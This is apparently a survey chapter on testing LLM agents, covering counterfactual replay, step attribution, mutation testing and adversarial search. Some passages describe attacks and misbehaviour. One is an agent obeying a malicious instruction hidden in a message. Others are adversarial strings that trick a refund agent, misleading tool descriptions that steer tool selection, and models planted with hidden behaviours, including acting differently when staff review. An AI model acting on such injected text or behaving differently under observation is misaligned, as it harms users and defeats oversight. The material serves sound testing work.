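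In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how often testing one change at a time misses failures that appear when two changes are combined. They tested models that answer questions about images, using five kinds of change to the image (such as blur) and five to the question (such as typos), each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations of an image change with a question change. One Qwen model passed all 40 single changes on 540 questions, and another did so on 658. On 26% to 29% of those questions, the model failed at least one of the combinations.

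Chance explains little of this, since about 90% of the failures happened again when the researchers reran them, while fewer than 1% of comparable successes turned into failures. But fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed, and even rare failures add up over 400 combinations per question. These models answered in a single step, so interactions may be more or less common in agents.

In the same data, a covering array of 25 combinations, chosen to cover pairs of values, found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Trying the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% with the same number of queries, and starting with the combinations that had caused failures in other models found about 80%. Many failures depended on a particular combination of four values rather than two: the kind and strength of the image change, and the kind and strength of the text change.

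If an agent does worse on a variant with every feature changed, a tester can also restore one feature at a time. In the example of the famous project, restoring either the names or the documentation would recover most of the lost success, whereas changing either one alone had almost no effect.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the shop's refund agent wrongly refunds a kettle that arrived 45 days ago, past the 30-day limit. The customer had asked for their "money back", and the tester suspects the phrase prompted the refund. The agent makes the same mistake in 40 of 100 new runs with the phrase, and in 10 of 100 runs where the customer writes "refund" instead.

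This is an intervention, in which the tester changes a feature and starts a new run. Setting aside sampling error, the phrase makes wrong refunds four times as likely. The tester might also want to know whether the agent would have refused the original customer if they had written "refund". That is a counterfactual question, about what that same run would have done if one thing had been different and all its chance events had turned out the same way.

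The success rates can only narrow down the answer. Out of 100 runs, 40 end in a wrong refund with the phrase and 10 with the other wording, so the phrase must be responsible for at least 30 of the 40. It could be responsible for all 40 if it also prevents the 10 that the other wording would have caused. So between 75% and 100% of the wrong refunds with the phrase would not have happened without it, but we can't learn from more runs whether this particular refund is one of them.

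Counterfactuals and interventions are often confused. Yang and colleagues call their paired test a "counterfactual evaluation", but they ran the agent afresh with and without the cue, so strictly speaking, the test was an intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the two using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which places them on different levels.

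### Holding chance fixed

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a sampler then picks one at random. To answer a counterfactual question, the tester has to repeat the sampler's random choices. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a sampler that picks

next token = the t with the largest value of log p_t + u_t

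where p_t is the probability of token t and u_t is a random number from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. This picks each token exactly as often as its probability requires. The random numbers, or noise, are separate from the probabilities, so the tester can store them and use them again after changing the text.

For example, suppose the model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, and the sampler picks A. Changing the prompt then raises A to 70% and lowers B to 30%. With the same noise, the sampler must pick A again, because A's log-probability plus noise has gone up and B's has gone down. With fresh noise, the sampler would pick B 30% of the time, and the tester might think the prompt change had caused the switch.

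Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for a story about a sea captain, and it wrote about a Captain Lyra who finds treasure but loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. With new random sampling noise, the story diverged within a few words, but that could have been chance. With the same noise as the original, the story stayed the same for a while, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and got a happy ending. Since only the name was different, the name change caused the new ending in that particular story.

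Setting the same random seed isn't enough to give matching steps in two runs the same random numbers. A seed produces a fixed list of numbers, and if the changed text has one more token or the agent makes one more tool call, every later step gets a different number from the one it got in the original run. Epidemic simulations have the same problem. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) explains that after a simulated vaccination changes one infection, later events such as recovery times can receive different random numbers than in the baseline. It solves this by tying each random number to a specific event instead of a place in the list.

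The answer also depends on how the sampler works. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. A common kind of sampler lays them end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks a random point. The point 0.65 falls in B's part, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the probabilities change to 10%, 54% and 36%, B's part runs from 0.1 to 0.64, so the same point now gives C. The Gumbel sampler would still have chosen B, because B's probability grew by a larger factor than the others'. Both samplers produce the right probabilities, so the tester can't learn which counterfactual is correct from ordinary runs, however many there are. The tester has to know, or assume, which sampler produced the run.

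### Adding the environment

An agent's run also depends on chance events outside the model, such as a slow server or a website that changes. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, include these in a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each quantity depends on its causes and its own noise. A user gives an instruction X, the agent takes actions A, the environment returns feedback Z, and the agent writes a report Y:

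A = f_A(X, U_A)

Z = f_Z(A, U_Z)

Y = f_Y(X, A, Z, U_Y)

The U terms are the noise in each part. An intervention on X changes the instruction and draws new values for all of them. A counterfactual keeps the values from the original run, which takes four steps:

1. Recover the noise. U_A and U_Y come from the agent's own sampler, so the tester can record them. U_Z is hidden, so the tester has to infer it from the actions and the feedback (this is called abduction).
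2. Replay the agent with the new instruction and the old U_A to get its new actions.
3. Put those actions into a simulator of the environment, with the inferred U_Z, to get the new feedback.
4. Generate the new report from that feedback with the old U_Y.

For instance, if the refund agent's order lookup had been slow in the original run, it would have to be slow in the counterfactual too.

Farzaneh and colleagues tested this on an agent that configures a 5G mobile network. The "real" network was a detailed simulation, so they could rerun it with the same random seed to find the true counterfactual. The method had to use a simpler simulator and infer the noise. In 100 test cases, GPT-4 compared the resulting reports with the true one. It judged the method's report closest in 92 cases and the report from a fresh run on the detailed network closest in the other 8, even though the fresh run used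 the network that the method only approximated. The method's average error in predicted data speeds was also about half that of the fresh run (0.15 against 0.28).

This is good evidence that holding chance fixed matters in that setting, but most agents are harder to model. Each episode had only one round of action and feedback, and the instructions changed in substantial ways, such as the number of users, rather than in incidental details. An agent that browses live websites for an hour has no comparable simulator, and testers who use a model through a company's interface usually can't record the sampler's noise.

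### Finding the step that mattered

Another way to study a failed run is to ask at which step it went wrong. The step where a failure becomes visible is often not the one that decided the outcome, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out. In the case of the kettle, the agent might take five steps:

1. It looks up the order.
2. It reads the returns policy.
3. It decides that the order qualifies.
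4. It calls `process_return`.
5. It writes to the customer.

The wrong refund in step 4 comes from a mistake in step 3. Language models have difficulty finding such mistakes by reading logs. On Who&When, a benchmark of failures in systems with several agents, the best method identified the step with the mistake only about 14% of the time.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents a tool that restores the agent's exact situation at a chosen step, changes something, and lets the agent continue from there. It offers five interventions:

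- Resample the action, by letting the same agent decide again in the same situation.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace what a tool returned.
- Edit the conversation so far.
- Switch to a different model from that step onwards.

The tool uses resampling to assign blame for a failed run. It keeps the steps before step k fixed, lets the agent continue from there many times, and counts how often the run still fails. If the failure rate is well below 100%, something from step k onwards could have gone differently.

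Resampling an early step also gives the agent a new chance at every later one, which confuses the result. Suppose the agent makes the mistake in step 3 in 40% of runs, and everything else is routine:

| Resampled from | Runs that end in a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Step 1, order lookup | 40% |
| Step 2, policy | 40% |
| Step 3, decision | 40% |
| Step 4, refund | 100% |
| Step 5, message | 100% |

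Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because the agent also makes the decision again. Shah's point-of-commitment rule solves this by picking the latest step whose effect is still clearly different from zero. Here that is step 3, after which the agent is committed to the refund.

The rule finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which isn't always where the agent made the mistake. Suppose the agent checks the delivery date again just before step 4 and catches its mistake one time in five. Resampling that check would lower the failure rate to 80%. If the tester does enough runs to detect that drop, the rule will pick the check. Otherwise, it will pick the decision at step 3.

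### Sharing the blame between steps

Some failures happen only when the agent makes two mistakes. The refund agent might misread the delivery date and also skip a later check that would have caught the error. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a result among several contributors. This method adds the steps one by one in every possible order and averages how much each step changes the result when it is added.

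One of Shah's test cases works like this. A run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. (The paper gives the total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, which implies q = 0.3.)

- If both steps are resampled, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.
- If one step stays as it was in the failed run, the run fails 30% of the time.
- If both stay as they were, it always fails.

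The step that joins first adds 30 − 9 = 21 points, and the one that joins second adds 100 − 30 = 70. Averaged over both orders, each step gets 45.5 points, and together they account for the full 91. Judging each step separately, with the other left as it was, would give each 70 points, for a total of 140 instead of 91.

The tool's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third one. The tool samples the orders at random because their number grows very quickly with the number of steps. In real runs, keeping a later step while resampling an earlier one can also produce sequences that make no sense. For example, the agent might edit a file that it never opened in the new version of the run.

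Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial models with known causes, including one with three steps where the middle one decided the outcome. This is a sensible minimum test, and the method found the correct causes. Shah also demonstrated the method on a support agent that obeyed a malicious instruction hidden in a message, but didn't measure how often the method identifies the right step in real failures.

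Replay also requires the tester to restore the environment. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey by Liu and Li (2026), notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and outside services that change make this difficult, and that a text log isn't enough. Shah's demonstrations used mock tools, which have no lasting effects.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three corrected versions of a step, instead of letting the agent decide again, and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. The system repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs this way, but it re-executed the changed runs on only one of the four benchmarks and relied on a prediction of the outcome on the other three.

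A successful correction shows that changing the step could have saved the run, not that the original step caused the failure. An expert could often rescue a run at a late step by undoing an earlier mistake. When the later steps involve chance, one of the three attempts may also succeed by luck. If an agent succeeds in 30% of fresh attempts from some point, at least one of three attempts will succeed 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time, even if the corrections are useless.

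### What the methods reveal about one failed run

For the wrongly refunded kettle, each method would answer a different question:

| Method | What the tester could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New runs with "money back" and with "refund" | The phrase raises the rate of wrong refunds from 10% to 40% | Whether it caused this refund, and at which step |
| Counterfactual with the same noise | Whether this run would have ended differently with "refund" | How often the phrase matters in other runs |
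| Resampling each step | The decision in step 3 was the last chance to avoid the refund | Which feature of the environment led to the decision |
| Corrected steps | A better decision in step 3 would have prevented the refund | Why the agent decided wrongly |

A tester can combine the approaches by changing the feature partway through the run. With Shah's tool, they could keep steps 1 and 2, replace "money back" with "refund" in the conversation, and let the agent continue from step 3 many times. They would also need to continue from step 3 with the original phrase, because resampling alone lowers the failure rate from 100% to 40%. If wrong refunds fall from 40% to about 10%, the phrase affects the agent at step 3 or later. If they stay near 40%, the phrase may have affected an earlier step, for example by leading the agent to read only part of the policy. The agent may also have repeated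 the phrase in its notes, so the tester should check for copies before concluding that the phrase no longer matters.

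## Grading the test suite by planting faults

If the shop's refund agent passes every test in its suite, the agent may be sound, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. Rerunning the same tests can't show which. In mutation testing, the tester plants known faults in copies of the agent system and counts how many the suite catches.

### Four families of faults

Kahani and Bagherzadeh did this with ten systems in which several agents work together, all built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers. The systems had 49 agents and 47 tools, and every agent ran on the model gpt-4.1-mini. Each mutant had one fault, from one of four families:

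- Delegation faults remove, redirect or reverse a handoff between two agents, or add one that shouldn't exist.
- Tool faults take a tool away from an agent, replace it with another, rename it, or make it return errors or malformed data.
- Restriction faults permit a forbidden tool, delete the rule that forbids it, or forbid a tool that the agent needs.
- Agent faults remove an agent, delete its instructions, or swap the instructions of two agents.

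Three criteria determine whether a test has caught a fault. The coordination criterion is a change in which tools the agents use, which calls the system blocks and which handoffs take place. The outcome criterion is a change in the order of the steps, or in whether the agent completes the task or says it can't. The safety criterion is that the mutant succeeds in making a tool call that the original system forbids.

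Because agents vary from run to run, the researchers ran each test three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A test killed the mutant if at least two of the three mutant runs differed from the majority behaviour of the original. They tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 runs.

### The airline example

One of the ten systems handles the airline's customer service. A triage agent passes each customer to the question-answering agent or the seat-changing agent, each of which has one tool and can hand the customer back to the triage agent.

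A program uses this structure to derive a checklist of 13 things to test. The tests should reach each of the three agents, use both permitted tools, trigger all four handoffs, and try to provoke each of the four forbidden tool uses. A language model then writes one customer message for each item.

The fault types produce 35 mutants of this system. If the fault removes the handoff from triage to the question-answering agent, the triage agent reports that no such agent is available. Any test that needs the handoff kills this mutant by both measures, coordination and outcome. If the fault makes the lookup tool return an error, the question-answering agent still calls the tool, so the coordination may look the same, but the outcome changes because the agent can no longer answer the question.

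Another mutant lets the question-answering agent change seats, which the agent rarely does unprompted. The full checklist includes a message that pushes it to do so. The original system blocks the call to change the seat, whereas the mutant can carry it out.

### What the smaller suites missed

The researchers compared the full checklist with three selections from it, meant to imitate common practice. The developer suite covers the agents within two handoffs of the entry point, along with their tools. The task-success suite has one test that reaches each agent and one that uses a tool, if the agent has any. The random suite is a 10% sample. These are the shares of faults that each suite caught:

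| Suite | Coordination (983 mutants) | Outcome (1,010 mutants) | Safety (177 mutants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task-success | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full checklist | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The developer suite did best of the three, but it missed 78 of the 177 mutants that could make a forbidden call, for a score of 0.559. This score is not directly comparable with its 0.717, because the two cover different sets of mutants.

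Deleted restrictions had the lowest scores. By the outcome criterion, the three smaller suites caught only 19% to 28% of them. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's explanation is that deleting a restriction gives the agent a new ability that it seldom uses. But elsewhere they say that the restricted tool stays unavailable after the deletion because nothing in the mutant permits it, and they count no forbidden calls from these mutants.

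The low scores therefore don't show that ordinary tests overlook dangerous new abilities. The mutants that explicitly permit a forbidden tool are better evidence for that. The smaller suites caught between 49% and 62% of these mutants by the outcome criterion.

### What the perfect score means

The full checklist scored 1.000 by construction, as the researchers acknowledge. The faults change agents, tools, restrictions and handoffs, and the checklist tests each of these. The score also leaves out every mutant that the checklist failed to expose. Of the 1,084 mutants, the checklist exposed 983 by coordination (91%) and 1,010 by outcome (93%). For deleted restrictions, it exposed 100 of 126 by outcome (79%). Some of the rest may be equivalent mutants, which no test could expose, but others may be real faults that the checklist missed.

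A smaller suite's score is therefore its share of what the full checklist catches. In the airline example, the task-success suite had 5 tests, compared with 13 for the full checklist, and none of the 5 tempted an agent to break a rule. The comparison shows that such temptations are worth testing, but comparing suites of equal size would show more clearly how much the choice of tests matters.

A test can also fail to exercise the item it was written for. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) generated tests from the same kind of checklist, but those tests exercised only 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handoffs.

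Even tests that exercise every item on the checklist can miss a serious fault. Suppose the airline's lookup tool gives the wrong baggage allowance. The agents still use the same tools and handoffs in the same order, complete the task and make no forbidden call, so the mutant survives all three criteria. To grade the full checklist fairly, the tester would need faults from another source, such as past bugs in real systems or faults planted by someone who hasn't seen the checklist.

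### When chance kills a mutant

A test that sometimes fails for no good reason can appear to kill a mutant, as *FlakiMe* (2019) explains for ordinary software. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual behaviour in a fraction p of runs, the chance that at least two of three runs do so is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 20%, this is about 10%. If five independent tests apply to the mutant, the chance that at least one of them kills it by luck is about 42%. Larger suites have more chances for such false kills, so they can look better than they are. Kahani and Bagherzadeh acknowledge that individual kills may be luck, but they don't report how often this happens.

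A tester can measure the false-kill rate by rerunning the unchanged agent and scoring it as if it were a mutant. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports such a check on neural networks retrained without a planted fault. The procedure treated them as faulty in 6% of cases.

The majority rule can also be too strict. If a mutant makes a forbidden call in 30% of runs, the call will appear in at least two of three runs only 22% of the time. But the original system blocks these calls, so one successful call proves that something has changed. A rule that requires only one such call would catch the mutant 66% of the time.

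### How AgentAssay counts kills

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, replaces the majority vote with statistical tests. The paper treats an agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a model and the control logic that connects them. It defines twelve kinds of mutation in four classes:

- Prompt mutations replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text or delete an instruction.
- Tool mutations remove a tool, reorder the list or make a description misleading.
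- Model mutations switch to a comparable model or to an older or weaker one.
- Context mutations cut the input short, add irrelevant documents or reorder the material.

A suite kills a mutant if, in any of its scenarios, the overall verdict changes, the success rate changes by a statistically significant amount that meets a minimum size, or the distribution of some other feature, such as the number of steps, changes significantly. The verdict can be "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", which means there were too few runs to decide.

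Suppose the original agent passes a scenario in all 20 runs and the mutant passes in 16. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the drop isn't significant at the 5% level. If the mutant passes in only 15 runs, the p-value is 0.047 and the mutant counts as killed, provided the 25-point drop exceeds the minimum. But each extra scenario adds another chance of a false kill. With 20 independent scenarios and a 5% error rate in each, an agent identical to the original could be killed up to 64% of the time, so the tester has to correct for the number of scenarios.

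*AgentAssay* then calculates the mutation score in the usual way. Another option is to keep the probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no verdicts. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) estimates a killing probability for each test, the share of repeatedly trained copies of a faulty model that the test catches. A tester could estimate the same probability for agents from repeated runs. A test that catches a fault in 55% of runs would then no longer score as high as one that always catches it.

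Bhardwaj also gives a formula for how a mutation score τ relates to the chance of catching a real fault:

P(the suite detects the fault) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here δ is the size of the fault's effect on behaviour, and δ₀ is a scale that depends on the average effect of a single mutation. With a score of 0.8 and δ = δ₀, the suite should catch the fault at least 51% of the time. This bound relies on the coupling effect between simple and complicated faults, which Bhardwaj notes nobody has confirmed at scale for agents.

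*AgentAssay* reports 7,605 runs on five models but no mutation scores. The agents' success rate stayed at 100% in the main comparison of testing methods, and experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation. The paper is therefore useful mainly for its definitions, and it is not yet known whether its scores can distinguish good test suites from bad ones.

### Equivalent mutants in agent systems

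Some mutants behave exactly like the original. In the airline example, the agent that answers questions and the agent that changes seats have identical instructions, so swapping them changes nothing. Several of *AgentAssay*'s mutations, such as replacing a word with a synonym or reordering the tools, should also make little difference to a good agent. If such a mutant survives, it may be because the agent is robust rather than because the tests are weak.

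Other mutants differ too rarely for the tester to notice. Suppose a fault lets the question-answering agent change seats, which it does in one conversation out of 1,000. The tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. After three runs, this mutant would almost certainly look equivalent.

*AgentAssay* presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs on a set number of scenarios shows no significant difference. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can inflate the score. Suppose ten mutants all have real faults and the suite kills six, for a true score of 60%. If the tester presumes the other four are equivalent, they drop out of the count and the score becomes 6 ÷ 6, or 100%. If the tester uses the same runs to decide which mutants are dead and which are equivalent, this happens to every survivor, so any suite that kills at least one mutant gets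 a perfect score.

The tester should use stronger evidence than the suite's results to identify equivalent mutants. For a permission fault, they could bypass the language model and make the forbidden call directly, as if they were the agent. If the system carries it out, the mutant isn't equivalent, even if the agent would rarely make the call on its own.

In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) used separate evidence to select mutants of game-playing and robot agents. They planted faults in the training process, such as too little training, and trained ten pairs of original and faulty agents for each mutant. They ran each pair on the situations from its training and excluded mutants that showed no clear difference. They also excluded mutants that failed in over 90% of the situations the original could handle, since any test suite would catch those.

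They then graded two ways of generating test situations. In a simulated moon landing, with one of the training methods, the weak generator had a mutation score of 0.08 and the strong one 0.73. The score can therefore separate very different suites, but the gap was partly a result of how the generators were designed, because the weak one chose situations that the original agent handled most comfortably, while the strong one used a failure predictor trained separately for each mutant.

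Faults in tools pose a further problem because an agent's own choices affect whether it discovers them. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted false information in tool results, such as a report that a reservation had changed when it hadn't. An agent could check the reservation before telling the customer, afterwards, or never. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27. Runs of the same mutant can therefore test different things, so it helps to record what the agent had seen when it made its mistake.

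### Planting cues to grade a suite of variants

The same approach can grade a suite that changes the environment to look for hidden dependencies. For example, a tester could make five copies of the refund agent and instruct each to rely on a different cue. In the original case, the customer asks for their "money back", the kettle arrived 27 days ago, and the policy's first line gives the 30-day limit. `process_return` is the first tool in the list, and the kettle is the first item in the order.

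Suppose the suite makes four changes, one at a time. It would give these results:

| Planted rule | Relevant change in the suite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Give a refund only if the message says "money back" | The customer writes "refund" | No refund, so the suite finds the cue |
| Call the first tool in the list | `process_return` moves to last place | Wrong tool, so the suite finds the cue |
| Refund the first item in the order | The kettle moves to second place | Wrong item, so the suite finds the cue |
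| Read only the first line of the policy | The 30-day rule moves to the bottom | Correct refund, so the suite misses the cue |
| Check the delivery date only if staff will review the conversation | None | The suite misses the cue |

The suite finds three of the five cues, for a mutation score of 60%. One test changes the right feature for the fourth cue but still misses it, because the customer is owed a refund whether or not the agent reads the rule. Repeating that test with a kettle that arrived 45 days ago would expose the fault. To find the fifth, the tester could use the same late return with and without a notice about staff reviews. These additions would raise the score to 100%.

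With only five cues, the score is a rough guide. Even if the cues were a random sample of those agents rely on, detecting three out of five would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The tester might also plant only the cues they thought of when writing the suite, so it's better if someone else chooses them.

The tester should check that each planted cue works before using it, since the code cues that Yang and colleagues planted by training had little effect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that a model reliably shows the planted behaviour and keeps its other abilities. A copy that has become worse at everything might fail a variant for reasons unrelated to the cue. The tester should also run the unmodified agent through the suite, because if both agents fail a variant, the modified copy's failure isn't evidence that the suite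 found the planted cue.

The closest studies planted general behaviours instead of reliance on incidental features. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that generates scenarios to measure a behaviour the researcher chooses. They used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, and for nine of these the tool clearly distinguished the modified models from the unmodified ones. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, which the unmodified model already showed about as often, so the change was in effect an equivalent mutant. But they told the tool which behaviour to look for each time, whereas a tester looking for hidden dependencies usually doesn't know what to look for.

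Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an investigating agent look for the behaviour without telling it what to expect. The agent could make ten guesses per run. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text.

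The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it was over 80% for models trained on documents that described the behaviour, but much lower for models trained on example conversations. A suite of variants might likewise find most cues that a tester plants with a prompt but miss many that an agent picks up in training.

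## Random changes compared with adversarial search

A test suite can change the right feature and still miss a dependency if only a few unusual variants expose it. Most of the tests described so far used changes picked at random or from a fixed list. A tester can instead search for the change that harms the agent's performance most.

### The average drop and the worst drop

Adversarial robustness is how well an agent performs under the worst change in an allowed set. The tester has to define the set, which might contain every rewording of a customer's message that keeps its meaning, or every short text a stranger could post on a page the agent reads.

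Call the allowed set V. As before, p₀ and p(v) are the agent's chances of success in the original environment and on variant v. If a tester who picks variants at random picks v with probability q(v), then

average drop = p₀ − Σ q(v) p(v)

worst-case drop = p₀ − min p(v)

where the sum and the minimum both cover every v in V. The average drop is the degradation Δ from the VDL study. The worst-case drop doesn't depend on q, so a change counts in full even if nobody would ever make it by accident.

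Suppose an agent always succeeds in the original environment and on 95% of the variants, but always fails on the other 5%. The average drop in success rate is 5 percentage points, and the worst-case drop is 100. A tester who tries 20 random variants has a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of missing the weakness. It takes 59 variants to bring that chance below 5%.

Random variants can reveal a bad worst case but can't rule one out. For example, the average drop of about 2 points that Mahmud and colleagues found with VDL is only a lower bound on the worst-case drop.

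The size of the set of allowed changes also matters. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) give each kind of change a strength, such as how many times in a row a model paraphrases the instruction. If the set includes every change up to a certain strength, raising that limit can make the worst case worse but never better, while the average can move either way. The average also applies only to the kinds of change that went into it. Raj and colleagues found that agents that coped well with reworded prompts were still brittle when the environment changed.

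### What each measure is for

An agent's average performance under random changes predicts how it will do in ordinary use if the changes resemble those that occur there. *AgentPerturb* (2026) aims for this resemblance by adding realistic noise to tasks from two benchmarks and checking that each task keeps its goal and is still possible. Performance fell consistently across ten models. It depended more on which part of the interaction a change affected than on the type of change, and the main weaknesses differed between the benchmarks.

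Averages also help explain what an agent relies on. If moving the time limit to the bottom of the policy page causes wrong refunds for many different orders, the refund agent probably relies on the limit's position.

The worst case matters when somebody picks the change on purpose. If one message in a million tricks the refund agent into paying out, honest customers will probably never send it, and the average loss will be close to zero. But a thief who discovers the message can send it every day.

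The worst input an adversarial search finds may exploit a weakness that has little to do with how the agent normally works. For example, a search might find a strange string of characters that makes a shop's agent approve any refund. The shop should fix this, but ordinary messages don't contain the string, so the string can't explain why the agent approves ordinary refunds. In those cases, the agent might read the order and the policy properly every time. To learn what the agent normally relies on, the tester has to change features that are present in ordinary runs.

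Searching for the worst case also makes it more likely that a chance result will look like a real effect. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every variant, and a tester runs each of 100 variants five times, there is a 49% chance that at least one variant will show a success rate of 20% or less by chance alone. The tester needs new runs on the worst variant before believing the result.

Invalid variants are an even bigger problem for adversarial search. If 1% of the reworded messages leave out the order number by mistake, they make up about 1% of a random sample. But a search that rewards failures will keep returning to them, because even a good agent can't issue the refund without that number. Cases found by search therefore need closer checking than random ones.

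### Searching with feedback from the agent

Trying every change is rarely practical. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test with eight features, each with five possible values. Running all 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations at five seconds per test would take more than 20 days. A guided search runs far fewer tests by using the results so far to choose the next one.

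*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a search, CanTest, for agents that navigate simulated buildings. The agent receives an instruction to reach a certain object, along with camera images of what is ahead and to each side. It can move forward, turn left or right, or stop. It fails if it stops too far from the object or takes too many steps.

CanTest works in a loop:

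1. A language model writes a batch of instructions using lists of the rooms and objects in each building.
2. The agent follows each instruction, and CanTest scores the result.
3. CanTest picks one of the instructions, with a probability proportional to its score.
4. It changes that instruction mildly or strongly, and the agent tries the new version.

A successful run scores 0. (One line of the paper gives the values for success and failure the other way round, but the algorithm works like this.) A failed run scores

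F = 1 + λE

where E is the size of the error that caused the failure, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ steers the search towards abilities that have caused few failures so far. CanTest distinguishes four abilities: perception, memory, planning and deciding on the next action. If perception has caused 40 failures and the average for the four is 20, λ for perception is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5.

To find the error, CanTest compares the agent's output at each step with the output of expert programs, including one that has the whole map. Where the outputs differ, it substitutes the expert's and lets the agent continue. If the run then succeeds, CanTest treats the error as a cause of the failure, and it attributes the failure to the earliest such error.

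The score also determines how much to change the instruction. The probability of a mild change is

(F − F_min) / (F_max − F_min)

where F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest scores in the current collection. A mild change keeps the room and picks another object in it, so "go to the sofa in the living room" might become "go to the lamp in the living room". A strong change picks another room as well. If the scores run from 0 to 2, an instruction that scored 1.5 has a 75% chance of a mild change. The idea is to stay close to instructions that expose serious errors and to move further away from the others.

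Chen and colleagues compared CanTest with random testing and two other methods on three navigation agents. In the same testing time, each method found this many failures (the counts are averages, rounded here):

| Agent | Random | BehAVExplor | VLATest | CanTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApexNav | 81 | 166 | 203 | 251 |
| MGDM | 77 | 167 | 198 | 245 |
| Mem2Ego | 71 | 129 | 175 | 234 |

CanTest found more than three times as many failures as random testing and 23% to 34% more than VLATest, the best alternative. It found fewer when the researchers removed either part of the score, so both parts seem to help.

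The evidence about what caused the failures is a little weaker. When the researchers replaced the faulty outputs with the expert's, 81% to 97% of the failed runs succeeded. But CanTest counts an error as the cause of a failure only if correcting it makes the run succeed, so the figure should be close to 100%. Some runs may have succeeded by chance when the error was first corrected.

These counts are not failure rates, because CanTest is designed to collect failures. The 251 failures in ApexNav can't be used to estimate how often ApexNav would fail for an ordinary user. Both kinds of change also alter the destination, so each new instruction is a different task, and the agent may fail because the new route is harder rather than because it has a hidden dependency.

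A tester could keep the feedback loop but use different changes. For the refund agent, the tester might replace one word in the customer's message as a mild change or rewrite the whole message as a strong one, keeping the correct refund the same in both cases. The expert programs would be harder to replace, since few tasks have a complete map and a known best route.

A search that rewards only failures can also find the same weakness repeatedly. Sorokin and colleagues studied this problem in over a million tests of chatbots and in-car assistants. Their system keeps an archive of earlier failures and gives extra credit to tests that differ from them. In nearly all of the 18 configurations, guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing. The extra credit for variety reduced the number of failures found but widened the range of failure types in all five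 systems tested.

Variety is probably worth the trade-off when looking for hidden dependencies, because 200 failures from the same cue reveal only one dependency. CanTest did fairly well on variety. Chen and colleagues sorted failures on ApexNav into eight types and found all eight among 100 failures from CanTest, compared with six among 100 from the best alternative. Samples of 100 could easily miss a rare type by chance, though. A type that makes up 1% of failures would be absent from 37% of such samples.

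### When an opponent writes part of the environment

Agents increasingly choose tools from public collections, where anyone can publish a tool and write its description. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested how well agents choose when some of the descriptions are misleading. A search program picked ten candidates from a pool of about 300 tools, and the agent chose one. Another model added five misleading tools and rewrote them over ten rounds, each time based on what the agent had just chosen.

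Four small open models chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time when there were no misleading tools. When there were tools that only looked suitable, the chance that Llama 3.1 8B chose well in all ten rounds was at most about 20%.

Those figures aren't directly comparable, because one covers a single choice and the other covers ten in a row. An agent with an independent 85% chance in each round would also get all ten right only about 20% of the time. But the misleading tools clearly hurt performance, since a single round lowered the upper bound on success from 81% to 50%.

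Feedback made the search more effective here too. Two other ways of generating tools, with the same budget but no information about the agent's choices, gave upper bounds of 37% and 43%, compared with 20% for the search with feedback. Yeon and colleagues also tried five defences, but none raised the bound above 50% for the two most damaging kinds of misleading tool.

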